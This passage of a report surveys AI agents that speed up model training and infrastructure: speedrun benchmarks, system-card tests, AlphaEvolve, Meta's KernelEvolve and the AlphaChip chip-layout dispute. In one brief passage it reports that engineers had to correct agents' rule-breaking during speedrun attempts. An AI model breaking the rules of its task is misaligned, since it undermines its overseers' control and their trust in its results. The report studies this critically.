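The improvements carried over to a larger model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent worked on a 12-layer version of nanochat, Karpathy's small language model, and the gains added up when Karpathy combined them. On a 24-layer version, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, making training about 1.12 times as fast. The nanochat leaderboard requires changes to work on models with different numbers of layers, which discourages tricks that suit only one size. Still, both models are tiny by current standards.

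The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) describes two of the changes. The agent noticed that the attention layers lacked a scaling factor, which controls how strongly each token concentrates on the most relevant others. It also found that Karpathy had applied no regularisation (a restraint that discourages extreme weights) to one set of learned vectors. Both changes concern how the model learns, and neither was aimed at using the GPU better. They usefully corrected oversights in a program that an expert had already tuned, but they were not new methods.

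### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because many people have already spent a long time on the same program. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. In an April review, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors since May 2024. These records cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times.

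Contestants used both sources of speed. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists techniques including 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer, which raises throughput, and the Muon optimiser, which improves learning. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported from papers and libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and new ones 1.6 times. These gains multiply to about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. One contestant got a 30% speedup mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with published work, but a third of the records after January 2025 introduced new ideas.

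At least one invention from the speedrun, the Muon optimiser, has worked at a much larger scale. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it to train models hundreds or thousands of times larger.

By April 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. Intology's agent Locus and Aster Lab's Aster improved kernels. Dualverse AI's Station changed the learning-rate schedule and started training on shorter sequences. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Hiverge AI's agent changed how the GPUs share the work and altered some connections inside the network.

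METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but it would rate many recent human records similarly. The teams didn't disclose how much computation their agents used, and the record history doesn't show how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work.

### Reproducing what people had found

An easier task is to reproduce a record that someone has already set. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, built 19 tasks from the speedrun's early history. Each agent received the code for one record and tried to match the next, sometimes with a hint. The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

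fraction recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) ÷ (old record's time − new record's time)

If people cut a record from 4 minutes to 3 and the agent reaches 3.6 minutes, it recovers 40%.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. With pseudocode describing the change, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered up to 43%. It reached 46%, its best result, when it also had a written description and a short mock paper. DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and wrote faulty code.

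Agents did especially badly when they had to build on their own work. Given all the hints, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started the second task from the human record instead, it recovered about 60%. This matters because a long chain of improvements requires each change to leave code that the next one can build on.

All these models are now old, but newer agents also struggled at first. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, Intology tested Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch, and reported that they recovered only 9.3% of human progress. The agents used most of their allotted compute to tune hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and rarely tried to change the algorithm. The tasks and scoring differ from those in the 2025 benchmark, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

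### Learning efficiency alone

One track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, not the model or data. The track therefore measures learning efficiency, not throughput, so a winning optimiser could make the run slower if each step takes longer.

In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* described two weeks of work on this track by Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.7. The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. The best human entry reached the target loss in 2,990 steps, while Claude Code took 2,930 and Codex about 2,950. New records had to pass a statistical test, so a lucky random seed wasn't enough.

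The agents relied heavily on other people's ideas. When the engineers required every proposal to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Claude Code found one of its most useful methods only because it looked at recent public submissions after the engineers restarted it. The company's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to correct rule-breaking or restart an agent. The agents also made some basic experimental mistakes. They sometimes rejected a new optimiser without retuning its learning rate, and they seldom tested whether older additions still helped, although one careful round of removing parts saved about 20 steps.

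For its later *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect ran 18 models without internet access. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the human record had fallen to 2,600. The table shows selected models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of run in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
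| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 leads partly because it kept improving for longer. After one day it had closed 41% of the gap, only slightly more than Opus 5's 36%, but it went on improving for another week. GPT-5.6 Sol ran for six days and gained much less, so running longer doesn't fully explain Fable 5's lead.

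GPT-5.5 had done far better in May, when it could use public submissions and the results of earlier sessions. It also had much more time then, so the comparison doesn't show how much other people's ideas helped. Prime Intellect reports that none of the later runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful runs combined techniques that resemble published work. This was enough to recover most of the progress humans had made on this track, but not to exceed it.

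### The price of a one per cent gain

An agent may find real improvements and still cost more than a person would. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same speedup. The agent is better value only below that budget. Interviews with two prolific speedrun contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

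METR started six agent runs from the 78th record, which trains in about 86 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated horizons of between zero and $3,000. At $2,500 per 1%, the top of that range corresponds to a speedup of only 1.2%.

Some of the apparent gains were noise. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the original when METR tested them again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

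The cost of human labour is a rough estimate from very few interviews. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR considers its setup wasteful. A better setup would achieve the same gains for less money, but METR doubts it would make them much larger. The test also leaves out people working with agents, who may do better than people or agents alone.

### Speed tests in system cards

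AI developers run similar tests on new models before release and report the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which the model speeds up the training of a small language model. The score is the original training time divided by the fastest time the model achieves with all correctness tests passing, averaged over roughly 30 attempts. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of more than 4 times.

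| Model | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6 |

Anthropic produced these figures by retesting the models on one fixed type of processor, after discovering that earlier tests had run on different types, which affected the measured speedups. Some scores barely changed, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by 59%. The upward trend remained. Opus 4.8 scored below its predecessor largely because it tended to stop after one round of further optimisation. Its strongest attempts came close to Opus 4.7's, so the average depends on whether a model keeps optimising as well as on its skill.

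Opus 4.8 made this program 33 times faster but gained only a little on the speedrun. I think this is mostly because Anthropic's starting code was still easy to speed up, while the speedrun's had already been through 78 rounds of improvement. A speedup of 70 times has no clear equivalent in human labour, because Anthropic's reference point only goes up to 4 times.

By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped running these tests because its recent models had passed the highest human reference points on many of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 instead includes METR's findings from a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, though METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on similar tasks. METR also found that Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on two tests that required more open-ended judgement,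 one of which was a research project with a written report.

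## Reports from AI-optimised systems in production

A kernel that scores well on a benchmark can still fail or make little difference in production. Since 2025, companies that run large fleets of accelerators have reported how AI-written code performs in their live systems. These reports cover conditions that no benchmark reproduces, although the companies choose which results to publish. The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary agent, which Google has used on its data-centre software, the training of its Gemini models and the circuits of its TPUs.

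### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a division of labour in which people define what counts as a better program and the system searches for one. An engineer supplies a complete program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. **Pick programs.** A database holds earlier programs with their scores. The system draws one as the parent and several others as inspiration.
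2. **Build a prompt.** The prompt contains these programs, their scores, instructions, and any background the engineer has added, such as equations or research papers.
3. **Ask Gemini for an edit.** The model returns pieces of the parent's code and the text that should replace them. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
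4. **Score the new program.** Quick tests come first, and only programs that do well go on to harder ones.
5. **Store the result.** The new program enters the database with its scores and can become a parent later.

Like other evolutionary searches, AlphaEvolve keeps a varied population of programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) outlines two methods it uses to do this. One keeps good programs of different kinds, such as short and long ones, and the other lets several groups of programs evolve separately.

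FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from its language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines. It needs only thousands of suggestions, so Google can spend around 100 hours of computing time on scoring a single candidate.

Novikov and colleagues tested the design on two mathematical problems by removing parts of it. Results were worse when the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, and when the prompts contained no background on the problem. The team didn't repeat these tests on its engineering work.

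### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres

The first of the four engineering results in the 2025 paper concerns Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no new job can use those processors, and engineers call this unused capacity "stranded".

AlphaEvolve found a new rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The rule is

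score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and they reach that minimum when c equals m. Suppose a job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on one machine. The score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1), or −3. On a machine where it would take half of the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory, the score is −5.8. The rule therefore favours machines where the job uses both resources evenly, which makes it less likely that one runs out long before the other.

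The team scored candidate rules in a simulator, using past records of workloads and capacity. It tested the best rule on recent records that the search hadn't used, then introduced it across the whole fleet. Measurements after the launch confirmed the simulation, showing that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

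This is the most convincing of the four results because Google measured the gain on the running fleet. The risk was also low, since the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already determined can run the job. But the rule balances processors and memory, not accelerators, so the 0.7% gain may not mean 0.7% more capacity for training AI models.

### Two kernels

The second result comes closest to a model speeding up its own training. AlphaEvolve worked on a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, and changed only the hand-written rule that chooses tile sizes for each matrix shape. A conventional search could also find good tile sizes, but it would have to run again whenever the shapes changed.

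The team collected shapes from the kernel's users, gave half of them to AlphaEvolve and kept the other half for testing. AlphaEvolve timed each candidate rule on real TPUs. Because the tile sizes don't affect the mathematical operation, a new rule couldn't make the kernel's output wrong. The best rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule. Google put it into production, where it cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

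Amdahl's law shows how these two figures fit together. If the kernel took a share f of the original training time and became 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

so f is 0.01 ÷ 0.187, or about 5.3%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have saved no more than 5.3% of the training time. The estimate is rough because Google rounded its figures. A true saving anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the share between 2.7% and 8%. Matrix multiplication as a whole usually takes most of a large transformer's training time, so this kernel probably handles only a small part of Gemini's.

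The other kernel AlphaEvolve optimised was a version of FlashAttention for running a trained model on GPUs. AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate code that the XLA compiler produces, which programmers normally read only when debugging. The kernel became 32% faster (the announcement gives "up to" 32.5%), and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs became 15% faster. The speedup for the whole module is therefore between 15% and 32%, depending on how its running time is split between the two parts.

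During the search, the team compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. This check was stricter than those in most kernel benchmarks, and it took expert labour. Novikov and colleagues don't report that Google put this kernel into service. They describe it as something engineers could build into compilers later, so the evidence for the speedup so far comes from tests rather than production.

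### A TPU circuit

For the fourth result, AlphaEvolve rewrote part of a TPU's Verilog design to reduce the area and power of a circuit. (Google's AlphaChip works at a later stage, physical design.) The circuit does arithmetic inside the matrix multiplication unit, and engineers had already heavily optimised it. AlphaEvolve found a simple change that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU.

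Novikov and colleagues report that the synthesis tools, which translate Verilog into logic gates later in the process, independently made the same saving. The finished chip would therefore probably have been about as small and efficient without AlphaEvolve. The rewrite still gave the engineers cleaner source code at an earlier stage. It also showed that a language model could make an acceptable change to a carefully tuned circuit, in a language the circuit's designers could read. The team doesn't say how much area or power the change saved.

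In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called AlphaEvolve's gains for its own infrastructure and future models "moderate" and said that such improvements took months to feed into the next version.

### What Google reported a year later

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon of those TPUs.

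Google DeepMind doesn't say whether this is the circuit from the 2025 paper. Dean's description suggests something more surprising than removing unnecessary bits, but the company hasn't published the size of the saving or said whether synthesis tools would have found it too. The claim of regular use is more informative in one respect, because engineers may try a tool once out of curiosity but are less likely to keep using it if it wastes their time.

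Google DeepMind also reports these results:

- AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding which data a cache should discard. This took two days, compared with months for earlier work by people.
- In Spanner, Google's database, new rules for merging stored data reduced the extra writing to storage by 20%.
- Ideas for compilers reduced the storage space that software takes up by nearly 9%.
- The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and the model's quality also improved.

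Klarna's gain is far larger than the 1% on Gemini. Google DeepMind doesn't describe Klarna's starting code, but a payments company had probably tuned its code less than Google had tuned Gemini's. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of how light prints circuits onto a chip, so AlphaEvolve also affects chip manufacturing indirectly. Beyer (2026) announced in July that all Google Cloud customers could use AlphaEvolve. Wider access should eventually produce more reports from people who didn't build AlphaEvolve.

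### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta needs AI-written kernels because it has far more combinations of models and chips than its specialists can handle. Its advertising systems use more than 1,500 models on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by Meta's engineers, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one type of chip, and new generations of chips arrive every 12 to 18 months.

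Many of these kernels do routine work such as shortening lists or converting user data into numbers. If an accelerator lacks a kernel for even one such operation, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers. For one model, adding a group of ordinary servers to prepare the data raised the 99th-percentile delay from 61 to 97 milliseconds. A first working kernel for an operation can therefore be more valuable than a faster version of an existing kernel.

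Meta's agent, also called KernelEvolve, combines tree search with language models such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5. Each candidate kernel's score is the running time of the compiled PyTorch version divided by the candidate's running time, or zero if the candidate fails to run or gives a wrong answer. Public models were not trained on code for MTIA, so the system searches a library of Meta's internal manuals and adds the relevant passages to each prompt. For example, if a profile shows that memory access is slowing a kernel, the system retrieves documents about memory.

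*KernelEvolve* reports correct kernels for 160 basic PyTorch operations on each of three chips, and for all 250 problems in KernelBench. Meta's later article, *KernelEvolve* (2026), adds that every KernelBench kernel was also faster than PyTorch's. However, the best kernel from one search on addition, one of the 160 basic operations, reached only 0.7 times PyTorch's speed.

The paper gives detailed results for a one-dimensional convolution, which combines neighbouring events in a user's history. The two baselines are PyTorch's ordinary version and a known trick that treats the data as two-dimensional so that a faster library kernel can process it.

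| Chip | Speed relative to ordinary version | Speed relative to the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |

The gain is largest on MTIA, where the existing libraries are least mature. On the MI350, most of the apparent speedup disappears when measured against the better baseline.

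The H100 kernel is fast because it avoids repeatedly rearranging the data and because the search tuned it for the sizes that Meta uses. On a much larger size that Meta hadn't targeted, it ran at half the speed of the two-dimensional trick. Tuning for known sizes is reasonable because a company knows which sizes its models use. Meta's software chooses a kernel by input size and uses the vendor's library wherever the generated kernel is slower.

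The speedup also depends on batch size. For a chain of operations in another advertising model, KernelEvolve's kernel was up to 2.6 times as fast as PyTorch's on small batches, but only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast on batches of more than 512. Meta's deployed versions of that model use batches of 1,024.

For whole models, Meta reports that KernelEvolve increased the throughput of Andromeda, an advertising model running on Nvidia GPUs, by more than 60% over a baseline that already used PyTorch's compiler and vendor libraries. Meta also reports that KernelEvolve increased the training throughput of an advertising model on MTIA by more than 25%.

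A 60% rise in throughput cuts the time per request by 37.5%. If faster kernels were the only cause, the kernels that KernelEvolve replaced must have taken more than 37.5% of the original time. For the MTIA model, the minimum is 20%. Both are much larger than the 5.3% for the Gemini kernel, which helps explain why Meta's gains are so much bigger.

According to Meta, an engineer chooses the operation, the chip and the performance goal, and the company's kernel-writing system returns a validated kernel within hours. Meta also trains smaller successor models on records of the system's searches, with measured kernel speed as the reward.

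### From a fast kernel to a faster service

*Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with evolutionary search. Its developers used it to write a new routing kernel for DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models. LMDeploy, an open-source program for serving language models, has since adopted the kernel. Google and Meta, by contrast, test their systems on private code.

The kernel by itself is about 1.36 times as fast as the old one, and it raised throughput by 1.85 to 3.00% in complete runs of DeepSeek-V3.2. The same calculation as for Gemini gives routing roughly 7 to 11% of the original running time. The gain is small, but anyone who runs these models with LMDeploy can benefit from it, and outsiders can inspect the code and repeat the measurements.

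Many AI-written kernels don't reach production. For *FastKernels* (2026), researchers took several AI agents' winning kernels from isolated tests and installed them in 11 complete models on Nvidia B200s. Few sets of kernels worked without changes. Of the failures with a known cause, 86% came from conflicts with PyTorch's compiler or from crashes on input sizes that the isolated tests hadn't included. Some sets passed every kernel test but still ruined the model's output, including one that made an image generator produce only textures.

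After the researchers removed the faulty kernels, the complete models ran on average at 0.96 to 1.25 times the baseline speed, depending on the agent, although individual kernels were up to 6.6 times as fast. YOLOv10, a model that detects objects in images, improved the most, becoming up to 2.2 times as fast. Language models ran within 6% of their speed with the production kernels.

These results make Meta's 60% look plausible but unusual. Advertising models contain many custom operations for which no vendor has written a good kernel. Specialists have spent years on the few operations that dominate language models, so there is less left to gain there.

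Even a test on a complete model leaves out part of what happens in a data centre. *LLM4LLM* lists other conditions that a kernel may have to meet, such as working well with the software that groups users' requests and with models spread over many chips. The main advantage of deployment reports over benchmarks is that a company reporting a gain under real traffic has tested these conditions together.

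### Failed attempts, costs and what engineers would have found anyway

Published successes don't show how often the method works. Novikov and colleagues report that, on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. They give no such rate for engineering, so readers can't tell whether four useful results came from five attempts or 500.

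They don't say what the four projects cost either. They consider 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible. At that rate, a search through 1,000 candidates would use 100,000 hours, though timing a kernel takes far less. The cost may hardly matter at Google's scale. If a training run costs $100 million, a 1% saving is worth $1 million, and later runs can reuse the same rule. A smaller company with the same kernel might never recover the cost of the search. *LLM4LLM* also says that kernel searches in general are most worthwhile when many later runs use the result.

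Using these systems also takes human labour. People have to write an evaluation function that rewards what they want, which can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led the system to valid solutions. Engineering goals such as running time are easier to specify, but Google's projects also needed a data-centre simulator, a collection of real matrix shapes and specialists to check the results.

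The savings in human time are also uncertain. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve reduced the work on the Gemini kernel from "several months" to days, while Google DeepMind's announcement of the same result gives the human time as "weeks". Both human figures are estimates of how long such work usually takes, since Google doesn't report that engineers attempted the same task in parallel.

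It is harder still to know what Google would have achieved without AlphaEvolve. For the scheduler, the team preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning because its rule performed better and engineers could read and debug it. For the Gemini kernel, the 23% was measured against a rule that experts had written earlier. Novikov and colleagues don't report how much a conventional search over tile sizes would have gained on the same shapes, or what the experts could have done with a few more weeks. A fairer test would give engineers, a conventional search program and AlphaEvolve the same starting code and the same budget. Google has reported that another method found the same improvement for only one of the four results, the circuit.

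## Reinforcement learning for chip layout and the dispute over AlphaChip

Outsiders have run the kind of comparison that AlphaEvolve lacks for one stage of chip design. In 2021 Google researchers reported that a neural network could arrange the large parts of a chip about as well as experts, in hours instead of months. Google has used the system, which it named AlphaChip in 2024, on several generations of TPU. On public designs, however, older methods have mostly produced better layouts with far less computing, and Google and its critics still disagree about why.

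### Macro placement

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core, and lay out each separately. A block contains up to a few hundred large components called macros, mostly memories, and a far greater number of tiny logic gates. The netlist records which components the wires must connect. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros so that they don't overlap and the gates fit well around them.

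Long wires slow signals down and use more power, so shorter wires are better. But if the macros sit too close together, too many wires have to cross the same spot, and some must take detours. A detour can make a signal miss its deadline, the end of the clock cycle. Engineers only learn the true timing after software has placed the gates and routed the wires, which takes up to 72 hours for one layout.

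Placement programs therefore rely on quick estimates. The usual one for wire length draws a box around all the points that a wire has to connect and adds the box's width to its height:

half-perimeter = (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

For points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7.

### Placement as a game

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., *Nature*, 2021) treats placement as a game in which each move places one macro.

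- The state is what the network can see before a move: the netlist, the sizes of the components, the macros placed so far and the macro to place next.
- An action is a choice of grid cell for that macro. The network gives each cell of a 128-by-128 grid a probability, and the program rules out cells where the macro would break a hard limit.
- The reward is zero after every move except the last.

After the last move, a simple program that treats wires as springs places the gates in clusters. The system then scores the whole layout:

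reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, worked out how Google's released code calculates the three terms. Wire length is the average half-perimeter divided by the sum of the chip's width and height. Density is how full the fullest 10% of grid cells are. Congestion is the average of the top 5% of wiring-demand values, with horizontal and vertical wires counted separately. The formula doesn't include timing or power.

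Suppose a chip measures 10 by 10 and has three sets of points to connect. A tighter layout has shorter wires but more crowded cells.

| | Tight layout | Loose layout |
|---|---|---|
| Half-perimeters | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Wire length | 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20 | 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30 |
| Density | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Congestion | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Reward if λ and γ are 0.5 | −1.15 | −0.95 |
| Reward if λ and γ are 0.01 | −0.219 | −0.313 |

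The loose layout scores better than the tight one with the larger weights, but worse with the smaller. This affects attempts to repeat the work, because the *Nature* paper gives both weights as 0.01, while the released code used 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density. Google engineers later advised Cheng and colleagues to use 0.5 for both.

The network gets a reward only when it finishes a layout, so it has to complete many layouts to learn which moves were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for this low sample efficiency.

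Pre-training is meant to reduce the computation needed for each new block. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained part of the network to predict the rewards of 10,000 existing layouts. They then trained the whole system for 48 hours on up to 20 blocks, mostly from TPUs. For a new block, they trained the pre-trained system for up to six more hours on 16 GPUs and 160 CPUs. It could also place a new block without further training in under a second, with worse results.

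### Google's results

The paper claims that in under six hours the method produces layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The main evidence is a comparison on five TPU blocks. In each case, AlphaChip or a human placed the macros, and commercial software then placed the gates. The timing columns show how many picoseconds past its deadline the slowest signal arrived.

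| Block | Timing, human | Timing, AlphaChip | Wires in metres, human | Wires in metres, AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 84 | 51.12 | 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 | 59 | 62.92 | 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 | 11 | 20.74 | 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 | 52 | 29.16 | 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 | 68 | 37.99 | 36.59 |

AlphaChip's layouts had better timing than the human layouts for the slowest signal in all five blocks, and their wires were about 2% shorter on average. But the human layouts did better on three blocks when all the missed deadlines were added up. RePlAce, an academic placement program, had worse timing than AlphaChip for the slowest signal on every block, although its wires were shorter on three. The six hours don't include the 48 hours of pre-training, which Google could spread over many blocks.

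Google then used the method in products. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report 10 AlphaChip layouts in Google's TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU. Google's Axion, a general-purpose processor, used seven. They also write that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) measures that lead by wire length, not by the speed or power of the finished chips.

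Goldie and colleagues also describe a May 2020 study of 20 TPU blocks in which engineers ranked layouts without knowing which method had made them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4 with three ties, and another by 15 to 1 with four ties. This is Google's best evidence that it had reason to prefer AlphaChip, but the company hasn't published the layouts, and licence terms prevent it from naming the commercial programs.

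### The first outside test

Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, ran Google's released code on designs that Google hadn't chosen. They rewrote two parts that Google had supplied only as compiled programs. Their three main designs were the Ariane processor, with 133 macros; BlackParrot, with 220; and MemPool Group, with 324. They laid out each design for a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre manufacturing process, making six test cases.

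One baseline was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It makes random changes to a complete layout, such as swapping two macros, and like FlexFlow's search it sometimes accepts a worse result. Other baselines included human experts, RePlAce, and a placement program sold by the software company Cadence.

Simulated annealing scored better than AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own formula in four of the six cases, and produced shorter wires in five. AlphaChip did better than simulated annealing on total missed deadlines in four. Human experts did better than AlphaChip on the two larger designs. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, AlphaChip's layout needed 36.8 metres of wire, compared with 25.9 for the human's and 23.1 for Cadence's.

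Cheng and colleagues also used 17 older IBM circuits, a standard academic test set from 2004. Simulated annealing scored better than reinforcement learning on all of them, and RePlAce scored better still. The confusion over weights doesn't explain this, because simulated annealing also scored better with all three pairs of weights on the two circuits where the team tried them.

### The False Dawn

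In *The False Dawn* (2023), Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, combined these results with an unpublished study by other Google researchers, who had access to 20 TPU blocks. He argued that AlphaChip had beaten weak baselines. He said the original team had given simulated annealing too few kinds of move and had run RePlAce on clusters of gates, although RePlAce was designed to place gates individually.

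Markov reports that AlphaChip's wires were 60% longer than RePlAce's on one IBM circuit. AlphaChip can place macros only at the centres of grid cells, which spreads small ones too far apart. Markov also reports that AlphaChip needed 32 to 81 hours on the three San Diego designs at 45 nanometres, while Cadence's program needed between three minutes and two hours.

He also questioned whether the original timing results meant anything, because timing varies a lot between runs. When Cheng and colleagues repeated AlphaChip's run on Ariane, the standard deviation of total missed deadlines was 57% of the average. Such noise is a good reason to distrust a comparison on five blocks, but it doesn't fully explain the result for the slowest signal. If each block were a coin toss, AlphaChip would win all five only once in 32 tries, assuming Google chose the blocks fairly.

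Markov's other evidence includes a 2023 contest for macro placement, in which the organisers tested entries on 198 hidden designs. The top six teams all used conventional optimisation. But Google didn't enter, and the scoring penalised programs that took longer than ten minutes, so the contest is weak evidence of the quality AlphaChip could reach with more time.

People on both sides of the dispute have interests in the outcome. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own work. Among the critics, Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego team, helped create RePlAce, reviewed the *Nature* paper and supervised Markov's doctorate. Goldie and colleagues add that Markov co-authored the unpublished Google study and didn't disclose it. An internal Google committee had rejected that study after finding that the experiments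 didn't support the conclusions. The critics' interests don't affect the San Diego results, which others can check, but they make Markov's review less independent than a reader might assume.

A former Google researcher who sued the company over his dismissal has also alleged fraud. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They cite a sworn declaration in which a Google investigator says the researcher admitted he had no evidence for his suspicion.

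### The replies and a second round of tests

Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team hadn't run the method as published. Cheng and colleagues tested many of the objections in a peer-reviewed follow-up, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2025).

The main objection was that Cheng and colleagues had left out pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. In the original experiments on Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. Cheng and colleagues had followed the instructions with Google's code, according to which training from scratch worked as well as pre-training. Google hadn't yet released a pre-trained network, and only did so in August 2024, with one trained on 20 TPU blocks.

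In the 2025 study, the team gave this network further training on each design. They also improved simulated annealing by running 80 searches at once and regularly replacing the rest with copies of the best eight. The table gives wire length in metres for a 7-nanometre process.

| Method | Ariane | BlackParrot | MemPool Group | Hours for BlackParrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.01 | 8.88 | 27.21 | 58 |
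| Simulated annealing | 0.89 | 7.27 | 26.90 | 10 |
| RePlAce | 0.92 | 6.72 | 26.24 | 0.2 |
| Cadence's program | 0.84 | 6.10 | 23.26 | 0.7 |
| Human experts | 1.18 | 6.52 | 24.57 | under 12 |

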